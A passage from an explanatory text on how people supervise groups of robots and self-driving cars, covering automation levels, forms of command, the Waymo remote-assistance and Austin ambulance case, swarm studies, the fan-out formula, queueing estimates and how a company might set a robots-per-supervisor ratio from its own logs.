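A single automation level describes a whole system poorly, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The ten-step scale fits deciding and acting best. For gathering and analysing information, a level is a rougher measure of how much work the software does alone.

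Suppose twelve drones are searching a valley for a missing walker, and each takes one picture a second. Together they take 43,200 pictures an hour. A supervisor who spends two seconds on each could look at 1,800, or about 4 per cent, so software has to do most of the analysis. If it flags one picture in a thousand, the supervisor has about 43 an hour to examine.

When the software flags a picture, a drone should go back for a closer look. A wrong choice wastes a few minutes of flight, so the software can send the nearest drone and tell the supervisor afterwards (level 7). But dropping the team's only medical kit can't be undone, and the decision comes up perhaps once in a search and takes seconds to approve, so the software should wait for the supervisor's approval (level 5).

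Drones would hover while waiting for permission to turn round if the whole system were set to level 5. If it were all set to level 7, the kit might land beside a scarecrow before anyone knew.

The functions also affect one another. A supervisor who approves the drop sees only the pictures that the software flagged. If the software misses a walker in a grey coat, the approval rule doesn't help, because the supervisor never receives a request. Companies that promise human approval should therefore also explain what their software discards. In this example, checking a random sample of 100 discarded pictures would take just over three minutes.

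### Forms of command

Approval and veto, which look similar on the scale, differ sharply when the supervisor is busy. Suppose 30 robots send requests at once and each request takes six seconds to judge. If the robots need approval, the last one waits three minutes. If they act unless someone objects within ten seconds, the supervisor has time to judge only one request, and the other 29 robots go ahead unchecked. A veto therefore gives the least protection when the supervisor has the most requests to judge. This weakness matters especially in disputes over approving attacks.

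Other forms of command apply to the group as a whole. *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* (Crandall, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) compares several of them for a simulated swarm that chooses a site the way honeybees choose a nest. Robots explore, return to a hub and advertise what they found, advertising good sites for longer. Other robots visit the advertised sites, and when enough robots favour one site, the whole group moves there.

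A supervisor can steer such a swarm by changing its parameters. If the robots keep advertising poor sites, the supervisor can shorten the time each robot spends advertising, so that they keep searching. This takes one message, and the supervisor does not need to see the robots. However, the supervisor does need to understand how changing one parameter will alter the behaviour of the whole group, so this method is a poor choice for beginners.

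The supervisor can also place a virtual beacon that attracts or repels the robots, which in effect changes their surroundings and is easier to understand. Crandall and colleagues deliberately made their beacons weak. Some robots ignore them, each beacon expires, and the supervisor has to wait before placing another, so a distracted supervisor cannot leave the swarm stuck in one place.

In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, Brown, Goodrich and colleagues describe a trade-off between span and persistence when a person steers a group through a few leader robots. Span is the number of robots the person influences, and persistence is how long the influence lasts. Someone who can reach every robot can turn the group quickly, while someone who can reach only one may have to keep influencing it for a long time and may never succeed.

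A play, such as surveying a building, lets the supervisor ignore these dynamics and think about the mission. But if the supervisor picks the wrong building, the robots will still survey it. Crandall and colleagues warn that a swarm has no model of strategy with which to correct a bad choice of play.

| Form of command | Supervisor's work as the group grows | If the supervisor stops responding |
|---|---|---|
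| Teleoperation | One person for each moving robot | The robot should stop |
| Approval before action | Grows with the number of requests | Work waits |
| Veto within a time limit | Grows with the number of requests | Work goes ahead |
| Play | Nearly constant | The robots carry on with the play |
| Leader robots | Depends on how many leaders the group needs | The group may return to its own pattern |
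| Changed parameters | Nearly constant | The new settings stay in force |
| Beacons | Depends on how often they expire | The group goes back to its own search |

The right-hand column is as important as the middle one. If a supervisor stops responding because of a lost link, an urgent call or a second emergency, the form of command determines what the robots do.

### Waymo's remote assistance and the Austin ambulance

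In Waymo's remote assistance, a person proposes an action and the car's software may reject it. This reverses the usual roles on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

According to Waymo's February 2026 blog post *Advice, not control*, the company has no remote drivers and its agents do not watch the cars continuously. When a car requests information, an agent answers, and the driving software uses or rejects the answer. Waymo requires the agents to hold driving licences. A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions.

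Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a car that meets an odd pattern of traffic cones may send a human agent a question about which lane they close. The agent can look through the car's outside cameras, rewind the footage and see a three-dimensional view of what the software has detected. The agent can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car keeps reassessing the road while it waits and may resolve the problem without help. It may also stop despite the advice, and then a roadside crew sometimes has to fetch it.

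"Advice" here ranges from giving a car a fact, such as which lane is closed, to drawing its path, which comes close to steering it. Neither post gives the share of proposed paths that the cars reject. If the cars accept nearly all of them, the agents are in practice choosing the route through difficult places, although the software still controls the braking.

An incident in Austin, Texas, in March 2026 tested the arrangement. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes how a Waymo car, there to pick up a passenger near a mass shooting, stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. About 30 seconds into a bystander's video, a police officer arrived and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He got in about 30 seconds later and, while in contact with Waymo, took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and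 move the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and the police say the delay had no serious consequences.

These events are consistent with Waymo's claim, since nobody drove the car remotely. The drawback of the design is that someone on the spot has to take control when advice is not enough. In Austin, that was a police officer at the scene of a shooting. Axios's report does not make clear whether the car had asked for help before the officer called, so we cannot tell whether the agents were slow, the software rejected good advice, or no one gave any.

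Communication delay is a strong argument against having someone on another continent drive a car through traffic, but a much weaker one against having them move it slowly out of an ambulance's way. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 250 milliseconds between a car and its agents abroad, and 150 for those in the United States. If the delay is the same in both directions, a driver abroad would see a picture a quarter of a second old, and the car would respond a quarter of a second after the driver acted. In that combined half-second, a car travels about 7 metres at 50 kilometres an hour, but only 70 centimetres at 5 kilometres an hour.

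There are other objections to giving staff that power. Half of all messages take longer than the median delay to arrive, the cameras may miss someone crouching beside the car, and an intruder could misuse any channel that moves a car. Still, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Axios that people are remarkably good at muddling through new and uncertain situations, which is where machine learning does worst. An operating company that rules out remote driving should at least practise and time the handover to people on the street. The officer in Austin needed about a minute and a half for this handover.

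### Giving a swarm time to settle

A car blocking an ambulance needs a new order at once, but a swarm that is still carrying out its last order can do better if the operator waits for a while before sending another. Researchers call this effect neglect benevolence. The concept of neglect time, by contrast, assumes that a robot's work gets worse the longer nobody attends to it.

Waiting to give a new order can save time. Suppose that some robots are 1 metre apart and are spreading out to a spacing of 21 metres. Each second they close a tenth of the remaining difference from the target spacing, so they slow down as they approach it. The supervisor now decides that 11 metres would be better. If the supervisor gives the new order immediately, the robots slow down as they approach 11 metres and take 29 seconds to come within half a metre of it. Under the old order, they are still moving quickly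 when they reach 11 metres, after about 7 seconds. A supervisor who waits until then to give the new order reaches the goal about 22 seconds sooner.

Waiting helps only when the robots' current movement brings them closer to the new goal, as it did here. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of systems with linear equations of motion, and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment. They suggest that software could calculate this moment for the supervisor. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing*, found that people can also learn to come close to it.

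Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, looked for the effect in a search task. Their 21 participants steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it together, so a scattered swarm found few targets. Participants could stop the robots, order a heading or tell them to keep a suitable distance from one another. Each time participants ordered a new heading, every robot misread it by a random amount, then corrected itself every two seconds by averaging its heading with its neighbours'.

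Each participant worked with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots' links hold the group together, and it is zero when the group has split. With a delay, people waited to see the effect of one order before giving another. The swarm held together better, but people found fewer targets. The predictive display largely removed that loss. The remaining difference of one target could easily be chance, even though people gave about a third fewer commands than they did without a delay.

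The experiment showed that frequent orders loosened the swarm, which is a narrower claim than its name suggests. It cannot show that patience alone helps people find more targets, because Walker and colleagues did not ask anyone to wait when there was no delay. Participants also succeeded in different ways. Some told the robots to adjust their spacing early and often, which covered more ground but left the swarm further off the heading they had ordered, while others let the headings settle first.

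A supervisor's screen should therefore show whether the last order has taken effect. Software could also warn when a new order will undo a nearly complete movement, but it should not hold back a stop command for this reason.

### How much influence helps

Crandall and colleagues give good reasons for keeping a person involved. A supervisor knows what the mission is for and can change its goals, may have information that the robots cannot sense, and can help when the swarm meets conditions its designers did not expect. Their tests of 100 simulated robots without a supervisor support the last point. In eight of ten environments, most robots settled on the best site. In one of the other two, only 3.3 per cent chose the best site and 68 per cent chose a worse one, because traps and obstacles lay between the hub and the best site.

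Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, then measured how much people helped a similar swarm. On its own, the swarm chose the best site in 34 per cent of runs in three difficult environments. Thirty-six people each guided it three times with attracting beacons. Those who could place eight beacons at once succeeded in 69 per cent of trials, and those limited to one beacon in 61 per cent. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the environments contained patterns a person could recognise and every participant had a correct map in one of the three trials. With one beacon and a map that left out the best site, people succeeded in 4 trials out of 12, no better than the swarm alone.

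The best amount of influence depended on the information people had. When the map was correct, people with one beacon succeeded in 11 trials out of 12 and people with eight in only 6. In 4 of the eight-beacon trials, the swarm never settled on a site. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that people could prevent a decision by repeatedly placing beacons. When the map gave wrong values for the sites, people with eight beacons succeeded in 11 trials out of 12 and people with one in 7. People with more beacons explored more and checked the map's information. Groups of twelve trials are too small to establish either difference by itself, but the overall finding was statistically significant.

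A supervisor who ignores feedback from the swarm can do far more damage. In a separate simulation, Ashcraft and colleagues put traps around the best site and had a program keep directing robots towards it. The swarm lost at most 21 per cent of its members with beacons that only attracted robots already exploring nearby, but at least 80 per cent with beacons that also called robots out of the hub.

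To prevent such losses, the researchers wrote software that limited how many robots a beacon could call out before some came back. With the stubborn program in charge, the limit raised success in the three difficult environments from about a third of trials to 52 per cent. People working under the same limit succeeded in 50 per cent, the worst result of the three human groups. The limit left them too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites. A company that tests limits on its supervisors using only simulated ones may therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

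Another way to share control is to combine a person's wishes with the software's. Popović, Schlafly and colleagues, in *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, had 16 people collect treasures in a virtual city while adversaries chased them. Three drones marked people on a small map but could not tell adversaries from passers-by. The participants played ten five-minute rounds, covering five arrangements in two versions of the city:

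- no drones;
- a path that the participant drew for each drone;
- an area that the participant shaded for all three drones to cover;
- drones that chose for themselves, watching the player's blind spots and any people they had found;
- shared control, which added the participant's map of priorities to the software's and gave both equal weight.

The score was the number of treasures plus three points for each life left. Eight participants with under 1,000 hours of video game experience did best when the drones chose for themselves. They scored significantly higher than with hand-drawn paths, but not significantly higher than with the other arrangements. Eight experienced players did slightly better with shared control, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Shared control clearly reduced the number of commands compared with drawing paths or shading areas alone.

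The study involved only sixteen people and three drones, which is a small basis for any rule, and it used skill at video games as a stand-in for skill at supervising robots. Novices as a group scored highest with the arrangement that needed no commands, but only one of them preferred it. A company that asks its staff which system they like may therefore not learn which one they perform best with.

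The strongest advice against intervening comes from a simulation without any people. Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025), in *Should we get involved?*, modelled teams of four, six, eight and ten robots dismantling a nuclear site, under a central planner or an auction, with 40 runs of each combination. The chance that a robot would fail at a task depended on the radiation it had absorbed and the difficulty of the task, each on a scale up to 100:

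chance of failure = (radiation dose + difficulty) / 200

In "collaboration", a person took over a robot to help it finish its task, which cut the task's difficulty to a third in the model. For a dose of 20 and a difficulty of 60, this lowered the chance of failure from 40 to 20 per cent. In "intervention", a person took a robot away for another purpose, so its task failed and another robot had to do it. With four robots and a central planner, an average of 9.5 tasks failed without a person, 5.3 with collaboration and 17.9 with intervention.

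Bolarinwa and colleagues recommend avoiding intervention where possible, but their results cannot support such general advice. In their model, they assume that help works and that intervention makes the task fail, and they leave out any benefit from what the person does with the borrowed robot. If a supervisor took a robot off barrel-moving to put out a fire, the intervention would count only as a loss.

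The simulation gives more useful evidence about spare capacity. At most seven requests, each made up of several tasks, could succeed in each run. With four robots under a central planner, intervention reduced the average from 5.85 successes to 3.85. With ten robots, the average fell only from 6.45 to 6.20, because other robots could take over the abandoned work. A company that expects its supervisors to borrow robots often should keep spare robots.

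### When supervisors disagree

Large collectives need several supervisors, who may give conflicting orders without knowing it. The effect depends on the coordination structure. A central planner may follow the latest order, so two supervisors can keep reversing each other. In an auction, one supervisor may raise the value of a task just after another has lowered it, and both will think the robots are ignoring them.

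Robots that average their neighbours' values can settle on values that no supervisor chose. Suppose five drones fly in a line and each communicates only with the drones next to it. One supervisor holds the first drone's heading at 0 degrees, and another holds the last one's at 90. The three between them settle at 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees. The calculation is stable and every drone is working correctly, but the group flies apart because each drone has a different heading.

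Partition prevents this by giving each supervisor separate robots or a separate area. It is easy to understand, and each robot has only one supervisor. It also has the drawbacks of any division into groups, including idle robots that a busy colleague could have used.

A priority rule lets supervisors share robots by ranking their orders. Seniority is a poor basis for the ranking if the senior person has older information, so a rule based on the type of order may work better. For example, an order that prevents a collision could override one that speeds up a delivery. The software should tell the person whose order was overridden, who may otherwise keep planning around a robot that is no longer coming.

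Explicit transfer still divides the robots among supervisors but allows the division to change. *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms* (Miyauchi, 2024) describes a system in which a supervisor who needs more robots can request them from another supervisor. If the other supervisor accepts, robots move between the two teams along a chain of robots that also carries the supervisors' messages. In a study with 52 participants, the ability to share robots reduced the swarm's energy use but slightly increased the supervisors' workload. Simulations extended the method to six supervisors and 144 robots.

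Transferring a robot between supervisors needs a strict rule, because a lost message could leave two people in charge of it, or none. The safest arrangement is for the robot to obey its old supervisor until it has recorded the change, and for both supervisors' screens to show the name the robot has on record. Anyone should be able to order an emergency stop, but only the robot's current supervisor should be able to restart it.

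## Working out how many robots one person can supervise

The more decisions people make for the robots, the fewer robots each person can supervise. Researchers usually estimate this number, called fan-out, from two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again.

### The fan-out formula

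Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced fan-out in the early 2000s, and Jacob Crandall and colleagues developed it further. In its best-known form:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works well for 5 minutes after the supervisor attends to it, and then needs 30 seconds of help. In those 5 minutes, the supervisor can help ten other robots for 30 seconds each, so one person can supervise eleven.

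Each robot takes up 30 seconds of the supervisor's time in every 330, or one eleventh, which gives the same number. These shares are useful when the robots differ. A robot that needs 2 minutes of help after every 5 minutes of work takes up 29 per cent of a supervisor's time, slightly more than three of the others combined. The group is too big if the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

Fan-out also depends on the standard of performance the company sets. For example, a robot's output might fall steadily from 100 per cent to zero over ten minutes without attention. If the company accepts 50 per cent, neglect time is 5 minutes and fan-out is 11. Raising the standard to 80 per cent reduces neglect time to 2 minutes and fan-out to 5, with the same robots and supervisor. A supplier's fan-out figure is therefore of little use unless the supplier also states the standard.

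Mary Cummings and P. J. Mitchell pointed out in 2008 that robots also wait, either because the supervisor is busy with another robot or because the supervisor hasn't noticed the problem. Their version adds this time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting per interaction, the example becomes 300/60 + 1, and fan-out drops from 11 to 6.

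This count is conservative, because the supervisor can help one robot while another waits. The table below shows a check using standard queueing theory, with the same averages of 5 minutes of work and 30 seconds of help, but with both times varying at random (following an exponential distribution).

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait for help | Robots working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
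| 6 | 52% | 19 seconds | 5.2 |
| 8 | 66% | 33 seconds | 6.6 |
| 11 | 84% | 64 seconds | 8.4 |
| 15 | 96% | 137 seconds | 9.6 |

If one person supervises eleven robots, the number the simple formula gives, each robot waits about a minute whenever it needs help. Adding four more robots doubles the wait and increases the number working at any time by only about one. If the company can tolerate an average wait of 30 seconds, one person can supervise seven robots, perhaps eight.

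Even this table assumes that requests are independent, but one fallen parcel can stop every robot in an aisle. It also assumes that the supervisor can switch robots without first working out what the next one was doing, and that a robot can detect when it needs help. A robot that is cleaning the wrong floor sends no request, so calculating its neglect time from a log of requests would give too high a figure.

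### How effort grows with the group

Fan-out applies only to work that grows in proportion to the number of robots. Michael Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh distinguished this work from commands that take the same effort for any number of robots, such as drawing a search area, and from work that grows faster than the number of robots, such as untangling robots that block one another.

Most supervisors do all of these in the same shift. Suppose that a supervisor spends 10 minutes of every hour on orders to the whole group, 2 minutes on each robot and 3 seconds on each pair of robots. For *n* robots, the minutes of work in an hour are:

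10 + 2*n* + 0.05 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Including the time taken by pairs of robots lowers the number that fills the hour from 25 to 20. At ten robots, the pairs take barely 2 minutes, which would be easy to overlook in a small trial.

A company can raise the limit by moving work from one kind of command to another. If software takes over half of the individual requests, the supervisor in this example can handle 29 robots. This is well short of double the original number because, with 29 robots, the pairs take up about 20 minutes of the hour.

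### DARPA's field exercise with 100 robots

The largest published test of one person commanding real robots comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer with an emphatic yes, based on the programme's final exercise in November 2021 at a mock town on the US Army's Fort Campbell.

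The robots were small rovers, which cost about $3,600 each, and drones, which cost between $750 and $3,900 each. They had to search the town for a high-value target and secure it. Printed tags stood in for people, explosives and clues, which made recognition much easier than it would be in a real town. Some tags could "neutralise" a robot by radio, and the robot then had to go back to be revived.

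The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table, with no direct view of the robots. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan made up of plays, which it called tactics, such as surveying a building or cordoning off an area. The commander released the plan in phases and added plays as information came in. A program called the dispatcher translated each play into instructions. Unless the commander named particular robots, it chose nearby ones with the right equipment. The robots then planned their own routes, and fresh drones could take over from those with low batteries.

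#### How many robots one person commanded

Adams and colleagues report swarms of up to 139 aerial, 44 ground and 100 virtual vehicles, although their list of shifts includes one with 125 virtual vehicles. The largest shift had 140 real vehicles and 50 virtual ones, but two people commanded them. They divided the town between them and deployed 110 of the 190 vehicles.

The clearest example of a single commander came on 16 November, when the team performed for visitors. The team set out 91 real vehicles, and 74 of them took part in the first 35 minutes. After 30 virtual vehicles joined, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. That supports the title's figure only if the count includes virtual robots and is taken over a period of time. Far fewer robots were active at any one moment, because drone batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes and the tags quickly put many robots out of action.

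#### How hard the commanders worked

Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise around them. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these measurements to estimate workload, and an estimate of 60 or above counted as overload. The twelve shifts produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 reached that level. Adams and colleagues report this as 3.2 per cent, but 377 out of 12,181 is 3.1 per cent.

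The average does not show how busy some periods were. During the visit on 16 November, 70 of 432 estimates (16 per cent) showed overload. Because of rain, four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles.

The worst moments were not explained by the number of robots. The longest unbroken overload, just over four minutes, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with only 30 virtual vehicles. Later in that shift, drones began falling out of the sky in strong wind, and the commander could not order them home until their position data came back. In another shift, the data lagged by half a minute or more, and one commander called it "flying blind".

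Both commanders also said that choosing individual vehicles added to their work. At one stage the dispatcher could assign real and virtual drones to the same play, so one commander had to pick out virtual drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. In Lewis's terms, the effort of giving the command had been constant but now grew with the number of robots. A company that relies on automatic assignment to justify a high ratio should work out the ratio it would need without automatic assignment.

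#### Why the result does not give a staffing ratio

The two commanders had worked on the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week. The headset had no eye tracker, so the workload from looking at the display was estimated using a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. That may be the largest gap in the data, since one commander attributed 35 per cent of their workload to vision. The model also replaced missing speech data in several shifts, and the noise meter worked only intermittently. Stress probably raised the estimates of physical effort. There are errors in both directions, so the 3 per cent figure is rough.

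Workload also doesn't measure performance, which is needed to calculate fan-out. Adams and colleagues say the commanders completed their missions, but they give no mission scores to show whether 50 robots would have done as well as 100.

Finally, the commander was one of many people running the exercise. Safety spotters watched the robots, other staff changed batteries, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived neutralised drones. A team leader told the commander which buildings to survey, and the experimenter passed on radio messages. The exercise showed that two experts could each direct a very large group through plays, but it did not show that one employee could run a hundred robots without other staff.

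### Knowing what the robots are doing

A supervisor can keep up with every request and still lose track of the group. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, tested this with six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed in Singapore. Each pilot wore a headset that showed a three-dimensional model of a city centre and supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in separate seven-minute missions. The drones inspected five buildings by themselves, while the pilots launched recharged drones, changed routes and took over manually when a drone lost its GPS signal or came too close to something.

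The researchers first calculated a fan-out from timings in an earlier trial with three pilots. Each drone needed launching about once every 526 seconds, and a launch took 5 seconds. Each drone also needed a new route about 0.4 times per seven-minute mission, which took 51 seconds, and a manual rescue equally often, which took 38 seconds. On average, a drone needed attention every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a fan-out of 10.6. (The calculation has no "+ 1" because the 263 seconds run from one request to the next and already include the interaction.) Launches made up half of the requests but only a tenth of the work, so the number of requests alone would have been a poor measure of workload.

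In the main test, the researchers hid the display three times per mission and asked the pilots what was going on.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload reported by pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
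| Inspection points covered in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The pilots became much less aware of which drones were in trouble, and why, as the group grew from 5 to 10 drones. This happened before the group reached the calculated fan-out. The formula includes the time a supervisor needs to act but leaves out most of the time needed to stay informed.

Xu and colleagues treat 5 to 10 drones as the practical range and 10.6 as an upper bound. The fall in output per drone is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the buildings had only 532 inspection points, so 15 drones could have averaged at most 35.5 each, however well the pilot did. Total output was still rising at 15 drones, so 15 might be the better choice for a company that cares only about coverage and can accept losing a drone. One licensed pilot was comfortable with five in the real world, thought ten would be near the limit, and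 would fly 15 only in a simulator.

Pilots also worked differently as the group grew. With 5 drones, one pilot rearranged routes to finish small buildings first. With 15, the same pilot concentrated on keeping the drones safe and left the rest to the software. A simulation with six people can't show how common this is, but when supervisors stop improving the plan and only answer alerts, it may be a sign that the group is already too large for them to do all the work the company expects.

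#### When the group changes size

Robots break down, recharge and move between supervisors, so the number that one person watches keeps changing. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how such changes affect workload in an online experiment with 34 people. In each seven-second clip, a swarm of coloured drones crossed the screen and one drone vanished. Participants identified which of four colours it was and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

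The first study had 16 participants and swarms of 4 to 20 drones. The swarm size stayed the same from one clip to the next or changed by two. The second study had 18 participants and swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16. After a small increase, people tended to report the same workload as when the number had not changed, or a lower one. After a small decrease, they tended to report the same workload or a higher one. Accuracy barely changed in either case. When the number changed by eight or more, the difference in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

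Hunt and colleagues explain this as effort that carries over from the larger swarm unless the change is big enough to wipe it out. Habit could also explain it. Someone who has just rated twelve drones as a 5 may give ten drones a 5 as well, and reconsider only when the swarm looks obviously different. The paper reports no significance tests, and software would normally detect a missing drone by itself. Still, handing over robots a few at a time is easy, and the fall in accuracy after large increases is a reason to do so. The researchers' other suggestion, deliberately using a large change to reset a tired supervisor, needs much better evidence.

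### Why a low average load is not enough

Companies often judge staffing by how busy people are on average. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, made such an estimate for robot arms that learn by practice. An arm tries a difficult task, such as fitting a disk over a rod, and then undoes it to start again. If it fails to restore the scene, a person steps in. For *N* robots that share one person:

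average load = *N* × intervention time / autonomous time

The test tube task took up the largest share of a person's time. One robot practised for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help, so ten robots would occupy a person for 10 × 42/1,365, or 31 per cent, of the time. In the disk task, ten robots would take up 8.5 per cent of the person's time.

A person with 69 per cent of the day free may still be unable to take on more robots, because requests for help can overlap. Each robot in the test-tube task needs help about 3 per cent of the time. If the robots' problems are independent, then when one robot asks for help, the chance that at least one of the other nine also needs it is 1 − 0.969⁹, or about 25 per cent, so the person is already busy for about one request in four. If the robots share a fault, all ten may ask at once, while the average for the week hardly changes.

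Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. They measured one robot and multiplied the result by ten, rather than running ten robots together. They propose staggering the robots' practice cycles and pausing only the robot that is waiting for help. This is sensible when a paused robot loses only a little practice time, but it would not help a drone with a minute of battery left.

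### Reading Waymo's 70 agents

In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, or about one agent for every 43 cars. The agents answer requests from any car, as in a call centre, so this ratio is not a fan-out.

The 3,000 also includes cars that are charging, being cleaned or under repair. Waymo says the fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Assuming an average speed of 15 miles an hour, including stops, about 1,600 cars are on the road at an average moment, or 23 for each agent. The true ratio will be very different at 4 a.m. and on a Friday evening.

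Even a correct ratio is little help in judging how hard the agents work unless the number of requests is also known. If 1,600 cars each asked one question an hour and each answer took a minute, the questions would keep 27 agents busy. At three questions an hour, the cars would need 80 agents, more than Waymo has on duty. In a letter (2026), Senator Edward Markey's office asked seven American companies, including Waymo, how often people intervene. Markey told reporters that none of them disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

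According to the published figures, 70 agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo gives over 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride can use at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time. Agent time per ride is a better figure to track over the years than cars per agent, because parked cars don't affect it.

The 70 also include the Event Response Team, whose size Waymo does not give. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team could move a stopped vehicle, so its size matters more than the total to a city worried about blocked roads. The 70 do not include the crews who fetch stranded cars or the people who clean, charge and repair the fleet.

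A small company cannot just copy the ratio, because a large pool of agents copes better with uneven demand. Suppose requests arrive at random, take 90 seconds on average, and keep each agent busy 60 per cent of the time. With a single agent, the average wait is 135 seconds. If two agents share twice as many requests, the wait falls to 51 seconds, and if ten share ten times as many, it falls to about 2 seconds. The number of robots per person is the same in each case. This advantage requires that any agent can answer any request, and it disappears when one fault affects the whole fleet.

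### Letting software rank the requests

When several robots need help, a person or a program has to choose which to help first. Fleet-DAgger, a family of methods that Ryan Hoque and colleagues published in 2022, focuses on this problem in fleets that learn from the people who help them. Software gives each robot a priority based on signals such as whether it has broken a constraint, how uncertain its control program is, and how likely it is to fail. It then assigns the available people to the robots with the highest priorities and leaves alone any robot whose priority is zero. The researchers judged such rules by the fleet's performance relative to the human effort it used.

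The choice of signals matters because, in a learning fleet, helping one robot gets it moving again and also provides an example from which all the robots can learn. Helping a robot in an unfamiliar situation might teach the fleet most, but a robot with a familiar jam might be holding up more work.

For a fleet that does not learn on the job, a simple rule works well if the company can put a cost on delay:

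priority = cost of each minute's delay / minutes of help needed

Suppose that a robot blocking an aisle causes a loss of 10 a minute and takes 4 minutes to free, which gives it a priority of 2.5. Another robot causes a loss of only 3 a minute but takes 30 seconds, which gives it a priority of 6. If the supervisor starts with the robot in the aisle, the other one waits 4 minutes, for a loss of 12, whereas starting with the quick job makes the robot in the aisle wait 30 seconds, for a loss of 5.

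Danger and deadlines need a separate rule, so that a drone with 90 seconds of battery left does not wait behind a quick job. Xu and colleagues recommend giving priority to combined problems, such as a low battery together with a lost GPS signal, and postponing less critical ones, but they did not test this. Any ranking should also raise a robot's priority the longer it waits, or minor problems may never reach a person.

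Ranking shortens the important waits but doesn't give supervisors more time, so it can't make up for a shortage of supervisors. Ranking also depends on what the robots report, and a robot that is confidently wrong goes to the bottom of the list. This is a reason for supervisors to check a few low-priority robots at random.

### Setting a ratio from a company's own logs

Published ratios come from other robots and other work, so a company should calculate its own. Any legal limit on the ratio still applies.

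1. **Set the standard first.** For example, a supervisor should start helping within 60 seconds in 95 per cent of cases, and no robot should wait more than five minutes. Different kinds of request may need different standards.

2. **Record four times for every request:** when the robot stopped working acceptably, when it asked for help, when a person started to help and when the robot was working again. The gap between the first two shows how long problems go unnoticed. The log should also record the cause and how many robots were actually operating.

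3. **Calculate the work per robot.** Suppose that 1,000 robot-hours produced 900 requests, at an average of 2 minutes each. That is 30 hours of help, or 3 per cent of a supervisor's time per robot. The absolute ceiling is therefore 33 robots, with no breaks, no waiting and no other duties. Time spent on reports, handovers and calls from colleagues lowers it further.

4. **Replay the log with different group sizes.** A simple program can take the real requests in order, give them to one supervisor or a shared pool, and count how many miss the standard. Laying Monday's log over Tuesday's imitates a fleet twice as large, but it underestimates shared faults. If a network failure stopped every robot on Monday, the program should double the number of requests in that failure.

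5. **Choose the ratio from the busiest hours.** If 15 robots per supervisor meet the standard on an average day but only 10 do so on Friday evenings, the company needs more people on Fridays or fewer robots at work. It should also replay the log with automatic assignment switched off, to find out how many robots would have to stop if that software failed.

6. **Test the ratio on people.** The company can add a few robots at a time and occasionally hide the display, as Xu and colleagues did, to ask which robots are in trouble and why. This is best done in a simulator or with someone else on watch. If the answers get worse while the response times still look good, the group is too large for that supervisor to notice what the robots don't report.

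7. **Count the people outside the control room.** If one supervisor handles 15 robots but two technicians spend the shift walking out to them, the site has three people for 15 robots, and that is the figure to use in the budget.

A software update or a new site can change both neglect time and interaction time, so the company should keep spare supervisors on duty until it has enough new data to repeat the calculation.

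## Preparing for many robots needing help at once

A support team sized for average demand is too small when a power cut, network outage, faulty update or shared security flaw affects every robot in a fleet at once. Logs from ordinary weeks contain almost no record of such events.

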